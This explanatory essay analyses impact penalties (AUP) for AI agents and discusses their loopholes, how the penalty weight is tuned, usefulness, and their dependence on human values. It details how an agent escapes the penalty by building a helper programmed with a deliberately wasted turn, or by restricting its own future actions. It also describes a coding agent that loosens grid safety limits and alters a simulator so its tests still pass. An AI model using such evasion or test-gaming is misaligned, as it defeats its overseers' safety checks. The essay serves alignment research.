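Turner called this the primary open challenge in impact measurement. Agent-reward AUP seemed to meet it, because Armstrong's trick relies on a difference between the agent's goal and what the penalty measures. If the penalty measures the agent's ability to make paperclips, a helper that holds that ability constant also keeps the agent from making more paperclips, so Turner asked why the agent would build the helper.

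A reader called Ofer found a two-part answer, which Armstrong then set out for Turner. First, once the helper exists, the agent can do nothing forever, so its action always matches the baseline and the penalty is zero. The helper makes the paperclips, and the agent's reward counts them no matter who made them.

The second part concerns the construction. Normally, each step of building would incur a penalty, because pausing for a step would delay the helper and leave the agent with worse prospects. The agent therefore has to make a pause cost nothing. Suppose the helper takes N turns to build, and N is 10. The agent programs it as follows:

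- If the helper is finished on turn 10, it spends turn 11 holding the agent back and starts making paperclips on turn 12.
- If the agent pauses once and finishes on turn 11, the helper starts making paperclips straight away, on turn 12.

Either way, production begins on turn 12. At each turn, the agent's prospects are the same whether it keeps building or does nothing, so formula 5 measures no gain in power and the penalty is zero. The agent must fix this program early and make it hard to change. Otherwise its best plan would be to delete the wasted turn, and each step of building would again improve its prospects.

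Armstrong assumed that building the helper is *close* to the best plan for earning the task reward. If it were exactly the best, pausing would be just as good, the denominator of formula 5 would be zero, and Turner's rule for that case would make the agent do nothing. This might spoil the simplest version of the scheme, but Turner didn't rely on this objection and listed the agent's incentive to commit itself to permanent inaction as soon as possible among the main remaining problems.

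### An agent that ties its own hands

Armstrong came to think that subagents were a particularly clear case of a more general problem. A power penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can avoid it "by adding restrictions to its own future actions".

In the gridworld with the two buttons, suppose the robot can lock its own steering so that it can't turn while walking. It can then take the short corridor itself. It passes right beside the red button but can't turn towards it, so its measured ability to reach the button never rises. The robot has done what the penalty was supposed to prevent, without building a helper.

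An agent that can decide which choices it will have can also decide its attainable utility. Armstrong gives an extreme example in which an agent sits in a box inside its own helper. The helper has promised to obey the agent in certain circumstances that will never arise, and is otherwise free to accumulate power.

The one-step inaction baseline also gives the agent a motive to restrict itself. Because the baseline moves at every step, the agent may later make choices it would not prefer now. Armstrong argued that such an agent would sometimes give up reward to limit what it can do later.

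Turner basically agreed with the diagnosis, and wondered whether some other design would leave the agent without this incentive.

### How much the earlier repairs prove

Turner was not discouraged. Critics had said several times that a flaw doomed AUP, and he thought each flaw had turned out to be a design choice he could change. He appealed to Laplace's rule of succession, which says that if something has succeeded in all of n attempts, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). He would therefore be surprised if this flaw doomed AUP. He accepted that a problem that remained after all his other improvements was probably harder than the rest, but he didn't think this was strong evidence that AUP would fail.

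If we count the four changes from formula 1 to formula 5 as four successes, the rule gives a 5/6 chance that the next flaw can be repaired too. But a superhuman agent needs only one flaw that nobody has repaired. Under the same assumptions, the chance that the next ten flaws can all be repaired is 1/3.

Even that is probably generous, because the rule treats every flaw as equally hard to fix, whereas people tend to fix the easy ones first. Some of the repairs also caused new problems. Switching to the agent's own reward removed the protection against broken vases, and the new denominator led to Shah's result that fetching coffee is penalized as much as taking over the world. The earlier changes adjusted what the formula measures, but Armstrong's diagnosis applies to any measure of what the agent could do. Turner's record was a fair reason to keep working on the problem in 2020, but it gives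 little reason to expect that a formula with no known flaws would be safe.

### Later designs

A later paper, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), tries to control subagents directly. It is about agents that accept correction from people, and it penalises them for creating agents that don't, or agents whose own creations don't. This assumes that the designers already know which actions create such agents. In the short term, the paper suggests, they could approximate the list with actions that train a neural network on a goal that doesn't allow for correction. That would cover an agent that trains its successor in the usual way, but not one that sets a boulder rolling or persuades someone to help it.

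In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) keeps a form of AUP but does not rely on it alone. The agent has five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The fourth is the AUP term, which measures how much an action changes the expected values of chosen functions of the state, such as whether the off-switch works. The change is measured from their current values rather than from the values expected after doing nothing.

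This removes two of the features that Armstrong exploited. The penalty for doing nothing is no longer zero by definition, and the term doesn't depend on what the agent could attain if it tried. The change also makes the term less of a power penalty, since the term now resembles Armstrong and Levinstein's list of facts more than Turner's attainable utility. Turner had liked the idea of comparing with the present but found that it gives an agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown, because being switched off is a large change from being on. In Nayebi's design, deference has to outweigh that incentive.

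Nayebi makes creating a subagent an explicit action, "spawn", and requires every agent created this way to inherit the same five objectives. The guarantees depend on that requirement. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. Checking is feasible only over a limited number of steps, and a subagent can be programmed to wait until those steps have passed.

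## Whether a penalised agent can still do useful work

Even if designers had a formula that no subagent could get around, they would still need the agent to do something. Blocking loopholes isn't enough, because an agent that never moves doesn't exploit them either. Shah expected this to be a problem for impact measures. In 2019 Turner asked sceptics to explain their doubts in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, and Shah replied that it is hard for a measure to be objective, safe and useful at once. An objective measure doesn't depend on human values, a safe one prevents every catastrophe, and a useful one still lets the AI do useful things.

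An agent that does nothing is objective and safe, while an ordinary agent that maximises its reward is objective and useful. Shah thought impact measures were clearly meant to be objective and safe, but were usually designed with little attention to usefulness. He expected that a measure that was both objective and safe would sacrifice a great deal of usefulness, and that researchers would eventually have to address this.

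Turner had some of the same doubts. In five minutes, he listed reasons for pessimism that he shared or found reasonable, including that low-impact agents might be much harder to put to use than people hoped. A clean measure of impact might exist only for powerful agents. A measure that relies on the agent's predictions might also miss harmful actions if the agent predicts less well than a person does. That would be awkward, since designers would presumably want to test the measure on weak agents first.

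### What the agent may improve

Before settling on a formula, Turner tried to describe how he wanted a paperclip-making agent to behave under an ideal penalty, one that measures power in the everyday sense. The agent would make narrow improvements to the efficiency of production, and it wouldn't build lots of factories, copy itself or sit idle.

This is hard to reconcile with Turner's factory manager, who may not upgrade the machines, because a more efficient machine is an upgrade. Turner's two descriptions don't answer Shah's questions about what the manager may do, but we can work out what formula 5 implies in each case, if the manager receives his reward as each clip arrives.

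| What the manager does | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs a broken machine | yes | it would stay broken if he did nothing |
| Buys another factory | yes | he can make more clips later |
| Switches permanently to better steel | yes | fewer clips will be defective later |
| Makes the staff work late today | no | he gets more clips now and no advantage later |
| Gets people to hand over their clips today | no | the same |
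| Builds up a following that will keep sending clips | yes | he can expect more clips later |

The manager is penalised for ordinary maintenance but not for exhausting his staff. Formula 5 ignores losses of ability, such as the staff being too tired to work tomorrow.

Shah's question about curing cancer is harder, because research mostly consists of becoming more able to cure cancer. If the reward is for each patient cured, an agent can treat current patients with existing drugs and incur no penalty. Testing a new drug is penalised because it earns no reward now but increases the reward the agent can expect later. Such an agent would have reason to treat patients and avoid research, though research is the main reason for wanting a superhuman agent.

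### Repairing a machine or expanding the factory

Choosing λ well may not solve this problem. Repairs are minor and a takeover is enormous, but under formula 5 there may still be no weight that permits repairs and prevents a takeover. A small example with made-up numbers shows why.

An agent has a factory with one machine and earns a reward of 1 for each step it runs the machine. It can instead spend one step expanding the factory, after which it earns 10 per step. If the machine is broken, the agent has to spend one step repairing it before it can expand. The discount factor is 0.9.

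The expanded factory is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. Expansion takes one step, so the best plan with a working machine is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. With a broken machine, it is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. Formula 5 then gives these penalties:

| Action | Prospects afterwards | Prospects after idling | Loss from idling | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand | 100 | 90 | 90 − 81 = 9 | (10 / 9)λ = 1.11λ |
| Repair | 90 | 81 | 81 − 72.9 = 8.1 | (9 / 8.1)λ = 1.11λ |

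Running the working machine incurs no penalty, because the agent's prospects afterwards are the same as if it had idled.

With a working machine, the agent can earn 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 by running it forever, or 90 − 1.11λ by expanding immediately. It therefore expands if λ is below 72 and otherwise keeps running the machine.

With a broken machine and λ above 72, the agent knows that it won't expand later. The repaired machine would be worth 10 one step from now, or 9 today, and the penalty for the repair would be more than 80. So it leaves the machine broken. If λ is below 72, a repair leads on to expansion, and the agent has to pay both penalties. The total is

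−1.11λ + 0.9 × (90 − 1.11λ) = 81 − 2.11λ

which is positive only if λ is below about 38.

| Penalty weight | If the machine is broken | If the machine works |
|---|---|---|
| Below 38 | repairs it, then expands | expands |
| Between 38 and 72 | leaves it broken | expands |
| Above 72 | leaves it broken | runs it without expanding |

No penalty weight λ will get an owner repairs without expansion. λ would have to be above 72 to prevent the expansion and below 8.1 to make the repair worthwhile. Between those values, the agent expands but doesn't make the repair, which is roughly the opposite of what the owner wants. This is close to what Krakovna feared when she proposed the strawberry test, an agent that switches between doing nothing and simply maximising its reward.

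The denominator is part of the cause, because it makes the penalty λ/γ for every step of the best plan, as Shah showed. But replacing the denominator with a constant wouldn't help much here. The repair improves the agent's prospects by 9 and the expansion improves them by 10, so the two penalties would still be almost equal. Stopping the expansion would require a penalty of more than 8 per unit of improvement, but the repair is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 1 per unit.

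The deeper cause is that attainable utility assumes an agent free to do whatever earns the most reward. A repaired machine is worth 90 to such an agent only because the agent could then expand the factory. Suppose we instead measure what the agent could earn if it never expanded the factory from now on. The repair then raises its prospects from 9 to 10, and the expansion raises them from 10 to 100. With any charge between about 0.9 and 9 per unit, the agent now repairs the machine and doesn't expand the factory. To use this measure, though, designers have to tell the agent what counts as expansion, much as the factory owner did by mentioning capacity and machines.

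The baseline matters too, since an owner would probably see a repair as a return to normal, not a gain. Designers could compare the factory with its normal condition, but then they would have to define that condition.

The result also depends on how much the expansion increases output. If it only doubled output, a penalty weight λ between 7.2 and 8.1 would lead the agent to make repairs without expanding. That range disappears once the expansion multiplies output by about 2.1, because deterring a more productive expansion requires a higher λ, which also penalises every repair more heavily. So in this small world the penalty can allow maintenance while preventing a modest expansion, but not while preventing a large one, which is the kind it is meant to prevent.

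### Lowering the weight until the agent is helpful

Turner expected designers to find a workable penalty gradually rather than guess λ. *Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner, 2018), the essay that introduced AUP, gives the agent an impact budget, where a smaller budget means a heavier penalty, as a larger λ does. Designers start with a tiny budget, raise it slowly, and stop as soon as the agent is useful, because nobody knows which new plans the next increase will allow.

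Abram Demski, who commented on the work, warned that people would be tempted to go one step too far. Turner agreed, and he saw no way to find the lowest workable and safe budget automatically without bringing in human values. But he thought a formula with nothing to adjust would be worse than a procedure that lets designers learn from the agent's behaviour, because nobody would know in advance how much impact the formula permits.

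He later worked out when the procedure is safe. He illustrates this with a choice between odd jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, a newspaper route pays $45 for four hours, and tending a garden pays $15 for one hour. Let λ be the value you place on an hour of your time. If λ is above $20, you stay at home. If it is between about $8.33 and $20, you mow the lawn. Below that, you deliver newspapers, because the route pays $25 more than the lawn for three more hours of work. You never tend the garden, because the lawn pays more for the same time.

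Someone who values an hour at $10 is better off mowing the lawn than taking the newspaper route, even though the route pays $11.25 an hour on average. The route takes more time than mowing, and the extra pay comes to less than $10 for each extra hour.

An agent with an impact penalty treats impact as a limited resource, much as a person treats time. As the penalty weight λ falls, the agent chooses plans with more impact, and each further unit of impact adds less reward. Designers want to stop lowering λ after the agent reaches a useful plan but before it reaches a catastrophic one.

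To ensure that the agent does useful work, the designers need a gap between the best reasonable plan's score and the lowest score they would accept. Suppose each plan is scored from 0 to 1 for how well it does the task, and its impact is the total discounted penalty before multiplying by λ. Suppose also that reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1, the best of them scores 0.7, and the designers would accept any score down to 0.4. If λ is below 0.3, the best reasonable plan is worth more than 0.4 after the penalty, so the agent won't choose a plan that scores below 0.4.

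Now suppose that every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10. Even a catastrophe with a perfect score of 1 is then worse than doing nothing while λ stays above 0.1. The agent does acceptable work once λ is below 0.3, so designers lowering λ can overshoot that threshold by a factor of three before the agent could prefer a catastrophe to doing nothing. Turner also proved a sharper version, which uses the fact that a catastrophe has to beat an acceptable plan, not just inaction. With these numbers, it raises the factor to 4.5.

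Designers who halve λ at each attempt will land safely inside the gap, but dividing it by ten could skip the gap entirely. They need a rough idea of how well reasonable plans can do, and good grounds for believing that catastrophes have about ten times the impact of those plans. They don't have to list every plan or know how highly the flawed task reward scores a catastrophe. Turner accepted that the grounds for the tenfold estimate would remain informal, but he thought it an improvement to know which ratio to argue about.

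The starting weight also needs thought. In an exercise for readers, Turner described a team that has proved there is a gap and plans to start with a small allowance for impact. The team still can't be sure that this allowance is cautious enough, because the size of the gap is only relative. He suggested starting with the impact of making a single paperclip and raising the allowance by that amount each time. The self-adjusting weight that Overman and Bayati tested wouldn't be a substitute, since it rises only after harm has occurred.

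One reader worried about a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a task score of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Almost no penalty would outweigh such a score, and the reader thought a hard limit on impact would be better. Turner replied that the scores in his theorem can't go above 1. That answers the objection, but designers then can't apply the theorem to a reward that grows with every paperclip unless they first rescale or cap it.

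A reader of an earlier version raised a problem that a cap doesn't solve. A penalty weight that suits a car in a narrow tunnel could make the car shut down as the tunnel opens onto an intersection, where each choice presumably makes a much larger difference to what it can do next. Lowering the weight for the intersection would leave the car less restrained everywhere else. Turner's theorem is about choosing one plan from a fixed set, but an agent that works for years in a changing world will keep meeting new sets.

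### Whether catastrophes cost ten times as much

Formula 5 makes the ten-to-one ratio hard to reach. The penalty for one step is generally no more than about λ, so a plan can have a large total impact only by taking many penalised steps. In the factory with the broken machine, the repair has an impact of 1.11, and the repair followed by expansion has an impact of 2.11, which is only 1.9 times as large. Since the agent earns 9 from the repair alone and 81 if it also expands, the ratio would have to be more than 9 for any λ to deter the expansion without also deterring the repair.

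Discounting limits the ratio of a catastrophe's impact to a useful plan's. If every penalised step incurs a penalty of λ/γ and γ is 0.9, an endless series of such steps has a total impact of 11.1, ten times the impact of one step. If a useful plan contains two penalised steps, no catastrophe made up of such steps can have ten times its impact. With γ at 0.99, a useful plan can contain ten penalised steps and a tenfold ratio is still possible. Designers could move γ closer to 1, but a catastrophe would still need far more penalised steps than the useful plan to reach that ratio, and there is no obvious reason why it should. For example, a well-prepared agent might take over quickly but need a long time to cure a disease.

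Some catastrophes may have no measured impact, such as the escaped virus or a takeover by Armstrong's helper. Starting with a very large λ does not protect against them. Turner proved that at such a weight the agent chooses the best-scoring plan among those with the least impact. If building the helper earns reward and has zero impact, the agent prefers it to doing nothing, whatever the weight.

If we replaced formula 5 with a perfect measure of power in the everyday sense, the useful plan for a modest task, such as making ten paperclips a day with a hand press, would score far below a takeover.

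As tasks become more ambitious, it gets harder to set a penalty that allows useful work but prevents catastrophe, because the useful plan already requires much of the power that a catastrophic plan would. The technology needed for Yudkowsky's two identical strawberries could also do a great deal of damage. An agent that learns enough biology to cure most cancers has probably learned enough to make a dangerous pathogen. To stop somebody else's AI, an agent might need access to many computers that don't belong to it. The catastrophic plan might even require less power than the useful one, because starting a pandemic is probably easier than curing cancer.

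Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that impact would separate good outcomes from bad ones for the work that matters most. He wants AI systems that can help design and enforce agreements, build better-aligned AI, negotiate, and improve institutions. He expects the terrible outcome to be gradual. AI makes the world change faster and faster, people depend on it to keep up, and over months or years they lose the ability to choose where they are going. It isn't clear that this outcome involves more impact, measured objectively, than the help people asked for. Turner included these concerns in his list of reasons for pessimism.

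Christiano described a situation in which low impact is what we need. People would have the technology to transform the world, would have agreed not to, and would mainly worry about transforming it by accident. Christiano thought this situation unlikely and unprecedented, though it might be the best hope for someone very pessimistic about other approaches to alignment.

This objection seems stronger against measures of change in the world than against a power penalty. An AI that helps two countries reach an agreement could change the course of history without being any better placed to negotiate the next one. It would have gained no power in the everyday sense, so an ideal power penalty would not penalise it. But formula 5 would still penalise the preparatory work, since each useful meeting brings the reward for the agreement closer. A power penalty may also fail to prevent the gradual loss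 of control that Christiano describes, in which an AI's power never jumps. If each increase in power is about as large as the gain from an ordinary useful plan, a penalty weight that permits the plan may permit the increases too.

### Could such an agent be superhuman?

In 2021 a reader asked Turner how an agent that follows formulas 3, 4 or 5 could be superhuman. These formulas reward what the agent achieves in the current step and penalise it for improving its prospects in later ones, but almost every real goal takes more than one step. To make a paperclip, an agent may first have to move its arm towards some wire. This movement earns no reward, so the reader expected the agent to stay still.

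Turner pointed out that the agent adds up its rewards over time, so it can take a step that earns nothing now if it leads to enough reward later. But he agreed that the penalty for reaching towards the wire might be severe, and said this was one reason he was dissatisfied with formula 5, which penalises the agent for moving towards its objective.

We can use Shah's result to estimate how much this matters. Suppose a task takes one step of preparation and then gives a single reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty for preparing is 1.11λ, and the agent will go ahead if the reward is more than about 1.2λ. If the task takes ten steps of preparation, the penalties add up to 7.2λ and discounting reduces the reward to 35% of its value, so the reward must be more than about 21λ. Between these two cases, discounting alone lowers the value of the reward by a factor of about 2.6, but with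 the penalty the reward required rises by a factor of about 17.

The reader considered reward shaping, which means giving the agent small rewards along the way, for instance for moving its arm in the right direction. This works only for steps that the designers can recognise as useful. If the agent thought of a new kind of paperclip machine that took many steps to build, nobody would know to reward the early steps. The reader concluded that the agent would mostly do whatever a person thought best at each moment, and asked what advantage it would have over a system trained to imitate people.

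Turner didn't find imitation a particularly relevant comparison. The reader's conclusion goes too far, because an agent can accomplish a lot in a single step. If one action can submit a complete proof or the design of a molecule, the agent can earn its whole reward at once with no penalty for future ability, and its work can be far better than any person's. But then Hubinger's objection applies, and designers would have to make sure by other means that the proof or the molecule is harmless.

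Turner wanted an agent that carries out plans with the resources it already has and incurs a serious penalty for gaining more. He compared it to a walker who starts at 1,050 feet above sea level and can move freely between 1,000 and 1,400 feet. Formula 5 instead penalises the agent for every step of the best route, whether that step is at 1,060 feet or 14,000. Turner no longer expected to find a simple formula that captured what he meant.

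He had also changed his mind about which ability to measure. In 2020 he thought it more likely than not that the best choice for superhuman agents was the ability to earn their own reward. By the time of this exchange, he thought it better to penalise gains in the agent's average ability across many goals. That seems right for the factory. Control of the planet would help with almost any goal, while repairing a paperclip machine helps with few besides making paperclips, so an average would distinguish the two much better than formula 5 does. It would help less with cancer research, because the laboratories, money and knowledge of biology that research needs are useful for many purposes. Using an average also brings back the loophole that made Turner give up auxiliary rewards.

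An agent with a fixed impact budget could still use it better than people could. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner imagined giving an agent a solar system's worth of computing hardware. He expected its impact budget to stay about the same, but thought it might make several times as many paperclips by using the budget more efficiently. He also expected an agent to improve its own abilities only as far as its task required. An omnipotent agent, however, can undo anything, so the small reference action that Turner used as a unit of impact has zero impact, and under a rule he had added for this situation, the agent does nothing. Turner called this result trivial and not representative of how the agent would generally behave.

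A penalised agent may not need to be superhuman at everything. A few modest tasks might be enough under Dai's lower standard, where people use an AI only to reduce the risk of extinction. An agent could check a safety proof, look for mistakes in the design of another AI, or suggest an experiment for people to run. Such work requires little new power, so the gap between the useful plans and the catastrophic ones would be wide. Turner's procedure for lowering λ would then have a reasonable chance of stopping in time, provided the measure didn't miss the catastrophic plans altogether.

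It is less clear that these tasks would together be enough to bring about a stable and good future. One of Turner's own reasons for pessimism was that nobody had explained how low-impact agents would help the world get there. The agents would have to help while other developers were free to lower the penalty's weight further or drop the penalty. Turner later called it a fair criticism that a low-impact AI can't do really ambitious things, at least for now.

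## Whether the penalty needs human values after all

The agent in the factory couldn't tell a repair from an expansion. The remedy was to explain the difference, but the explanation depended on what the owner wanted. In 2019, several critics suspected that every impact measure would depend on human values in this way and so lose much of its advantage over value alignment.

### Where values can enter

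Lindner and colleagues divide the design of an impact penalty into three choices: what to compare the agent's action with, how to measure the difference, and how heavily to penalise it. Designers have to give the agent a description of the world before they make any of these choices.

The designers of a hospital robot might include patients, drips and doors in its description of the ward, but not the pattern of dust on the floor. Auxiliary rewards generated at random from that description will then be only about patients, drips and doors. If the robot runs the ventilators, the designers also have to choose a version of "doing nothing" that keeps the air flowing. When they lower the penalty weight λ step by step, they have to recognise which plans would be catastrophes, so that they can stop in time.

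At each point the designers rely on what they know about people, though they don't need a theory of ethics. The dispute is over how much knowledge of people a penalty needs.

### Air molecules and butterfly effects

When Turner asked for reasons for pessimism, Filan pointed out that a computer doing anything important gives off heat, which moves air molecules and eventually changes the weather. People also wait for its results, which changes when they leave home, whom they meet and which children they have. Filan found it hard to see how an impact measure could pick out the important changes without a description of the world very close to the one people use when they judge it. Producing that description might take as much human input as value alignment, and designers who had it could then do without the impact measure. Filan called this an impression rather than a belief.

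Attainable utility removes part of the problem. Turner compared two events. In one, a huge shell of the universe that nobody can ever reach rotates by 180 degrees. In the other, the Earth is ruined except for what one person needs to survive. Relative reachability gives the rotation the highest possible penalty, because no earlier state of the world can be reached again. Attainable utility gives it almost no penalty, because nobody could have done anything with that shell.

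Filan replied that the auxiliary rewards bring the problem back, since they determine which changes count. Krakovna gave the example that most random rewards in the real world would be for particular arrangements of air molecules.

This can shrink the penalty roughly a thousandfold, even in a small example. Suppose the world contains one vase, and each auxiliary reward assigns a random number between 0 and 1 to every possible state. While the vase is intact, the robot can choose to keep it or break it. Losing that choice lowers the reward it can get by an average of 1/6 of a point per step. Now add 20 yes-or-no facts about air molecules that vary at random. Each auxiliary reward now contains about a million numbers for the intact vase and a million for the broken one, and with so many numbers the two averages are nearly the same. The expected loss falls to about 0.00016. A larger λ would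 make up for this, but it would also penalise the robot for permanently changing any of the other 20 facts.

This may partly explain why random rewards worked well in the gridworlds, whose maps contained crates, vases and people but no air. SafeLife is better evidence because nobody chose what its auxiliary reward should represent. However, the agent still observed only the cells of a game.

Krakovna suggested limiting what the agent can perceive. An agent that can't detect air molecules will treat all their arrangements as the same state, much as people do. But it may also fail to notice a poisonous gas.

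Another difficulty is that, strictly speaking, no action has a low impact, since even taking a different route to work can eventually change who is born. Krakovna thinks people get around this by holding each other responsible only for effects that are easy to predict. For example, we hold someone responsible for an accident if they walk into traffic, but not if a brick falls off a building as they walk past. If designers copied this rule, an agent with much better foresight than ours could deliberately do harm through chains of events that the penalty doesn't cover. Designers could also limit the agent's foresight, but this would make the agent less useful.

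### Whether solving one part helps with the rest

A reader called Vaniver objected to the whole strategy, because dividing a problem in two simplifies it only if the parts don't depend on each other. Vaniver compared low impact to politeness, such as walking in a way that doesn't startle birds. An aligned AI would probably do this, but working out the rules of politeness first doesn't bring alignment any closer. A penalised agent weighs the penalty against its goal, so designers have to get both right.

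Someone asked why an accurate penalty wouldn't be enough. Vaniver answered that if the goal greatly overvalues some option, the agent will accept a large penalty for what looks like an even larger gain. Suppose a plan does 200 points' worth of damage and the penalty is exactly 200 points. If a flawed reward function assigns the plan 1,000 points when it is worth 10, the agent will carry it out.

Capping the task reward at 1, as in Turner's theorem about lowering λ, resolves this objection because no error in the goal can outweigh a penalty of more than 1. Designers could then work on the penalty separately from the goal.

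Demski was more concerned that a penalty that measures impact slightly wrongly might make the agent's objective worse than the task reward alone. Demski also doubted that anyone could be confident of ruling out terrible violations of human preferences while still so confused about what those preferences are.

### What is left for agent-reward AUP

Agent-reward AUP has no auxiliary rewards, so the objection about air molecules hardly applies. The molecules' positions don't affect how many paperclips an agent can produce. Butterfly effects are less of a problem too. Suppose a superhuman agent foresaw that slamming a door would start a storm that made steel cheaper. Its attainable utility would rise as soon as it slammed the door, so formula 5 would penalise it, but the penalty would be zero if the storm killed people without changing how many paperclips the agent could produce.

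So agent-reward AUP avoids the measurement problem largely by not measuring what people lose. It relies instead on the catastrophic convergence conjecture to connect the agent's gains with people's losses. The formula is value-agnostic in the sense Turner intended, but designers still have to define what counts as doing nothing and decide how much power is acceptable.

Vaniver's objection also applies, because the penalty in formula 5 is a ratio. Multiplying every task reward by 100 makes the rewards that tempt the agent 100 times larger but leaves the penalty unchanged. To choose λ, designers need to know how large those rewards can get, and they may not know this if the reward function is flawed.

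### A lower bar than value-free

Krakovna suspected that no impact measure could be both useful and truly value-agnostic, but didn't think this mattered much as long as designing the measure was easier than teaching an AI human values in general. This amounts to giving up objectivity, one of Shah's three requirements, in the hope of keeping the other two.

Krakovna's example was Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), a method Shah had helped to develop. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. For example, a robot enters a room where a woman called Alice has been walking around, and finds an intact vase in the middle. If Alice didn't care about vases, she would probably have knocked it over, so the robot infers that she wants it intact,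 although she never mentioned it.

To do this, the robot considers many possible sets of preferences θ. For each one, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to what it sees:

p(present state | θ) = Σ p(history | θ)

It then looks for the θ that makes the present state most likely. The model assumes that Alice usually, but not always, does what best serves her preferences. Suppose she can cross the room by two equally short routes, one of which goes through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten crossings. If she does care, it almost certainly survives, so an intact vase is strong evidence that she cares.

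The robot's final objective is a weighted sum of the inferred preferences and its stated task. Shah and colleagues compared this robot with three others in gridworlds, though they didn't test AUP.

| World | Stated task only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Moving toy train in the way | fail | fail | pass | pass |
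| Apples to pick, no stated task | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Train needs a battery, task mentions it | pass | only at a low weight | only at a low weight | pass |
| Train needs a battery, task doesn't mention it | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Vase far from Alice's route | fail | pass | pass | fail |

In the battery worlds, both penalties discourage the robot from using up a battery, because nothing will replace it. The RLSP robot infers that Alice wants the train to run, because one battery is gone and the train is still running.

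The method failed in the last world because Alice had no reason to go near that vase, so the robot could learn nothing about her preferences from finding it intact. When the researchers stopped telling the robot where Alice had started, it avoided the vase because, as far as it knew, she might have had a chance to break it.

RLSP still needs a lot of human help. The researchers gave the robot an exact model of its world and chose in advance which features could matter, such as the number of broken vases. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extends the idea to simulated robots, using neural networks to work backwards from what the robot observes. A few observations of a skilled performer, sometimes only one, were enough to recover fairly good behaviour. But according to the paper, such observations can't completely replace telling the robot what to do.

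The problem with the distant vase is larger for superhuman agents. Shah and colleagues note that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did nothing to put it there, so RLSP wouldn't infer that they want it. The method can reveal which harms people have had the chance to cause and have avoided, but nobody has ever been able to cause many of the harms that people fear from superhuman AI.

The same paper explains why doing nothing is an attractive baseline. People have already shaped the world to their liking, so an action is more likely to spoil it than inaction is. A penalty that compares the agent's actions with inaction therefore depends on human values already reflected in the world, even if its formula contains none.

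Supplying only a few values is another way to meet Krakovna's lower standard. Nayebi uses five ranked objectives, and the guarantees still limit the probability of a safety violation if the agent has learned each one with a small error. Five objectives are far fewer than all the things people care about, but someone still has to choose the five.

### How much information a safe goal needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy try to quantify how much designers would have to tell an agent. They analyse a highly capable agent that pursues a fixed reward function defined on outcomes. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. The looser limits put the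 grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout, but the agent alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

In Marklund and colleagues' model, an incompetent agent is safe. An untrained humanoid robot that moves at random falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal rearranges the world into something people would hate. They call performance catastrophic if it is below a threshold T, which lies somewhere between the performance of these two robots.

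Their first theorem gives a minimum for the information about people's preferences that the reward function must contain if the agent is to reach the threshold:

information ≥ D / p

where

D = T log₂(T / B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T) / (1 − B))

B is the base value, roughly what people can expect from a capable agent whose goal has nothing to do with theirs (strictly, the average plus half a standard deviation). The attainability p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over all the environments it might be in. If this chance differs between outcomes, p is the highest one.

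With T = 0.5 and B = 0.01, D is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.505, or about 2.3 bits. The bound is 2.3 bits if the agent could always bring about the outcome, but 2.3 million bits if p is one in a million.

We can see why by imagining a building with a million rooms. In each room, one door in a hundred is safe. The agent will wake up in one room, but the designers have to mark a door in every room before they know which. Raising the chance of a safe choice from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.3 bits of information per room. Knowing which doors are safe in one room doesn't help with any other, so the designers need at least 2.3 million bits in total.

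2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs, so this is less alarming than it sounds. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers might need far more information, because specifying one outcome for the coding agent, including every future prompt and log entry, might take terabytes, and they might need millions or billions of such outcomes. But D measures how hard it is to find *some* safe outcome, which can be much easier than specifying one in full. For D alone to reach a terabyte, B would have to be a decimal starting with nearly five trillion zeros after the point. Perhaps safe outcomes are that rare among all conceivable records of the future, but nobody has measured B or p for a real system.

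### Whether the bound covers a power penalty

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Real preferences aren't like this, since someone who wants to survive today will probably also want to survive tomorrow. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version that sorts outcomes into groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same value. In this version, p is the chance of reaching a group instead of a single outcome.

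They doubt that this helps much. If the outcomes in a group are all attainable in exactly the same environments, the group is no easier to reach than any one of them. But some groups are much broader. In almost any environment, a capable agent could probably bring about some future in which people are alive and in control of their lives. If p for that group were 0.9, the bound would be 2.6 bits. Turner's conjecture amounts to the claim that such a group exists and that designers can pick it out without describing it.

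The theorem also requires a reward that depends only on outcomes and that designers fix before the agent learns about its environment. A power penalty doesn't fit this description because it depends on what else the agent could have done. The same outcome may therefore incur a penalty in one environment and not in another. The agent also can't calculate the penalty until it knows how its environment works.

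An extreme case shows that the bound doesn't carry over. With a large enough λ, the agent does nothing, and its objective needs no information about human values. In Marklund and colleagues' example, a coding agent that does nothing leaves the grid as safe as it was, so zero bits can be enough for safety when the objective is about actions. The theorem doesn't settle how much information a penalty needs if it must also allow useful work. But it gives a reason to worry about loopholes, since an agent that can escape the penalty is again a capable agent pursuing a flawed goal.

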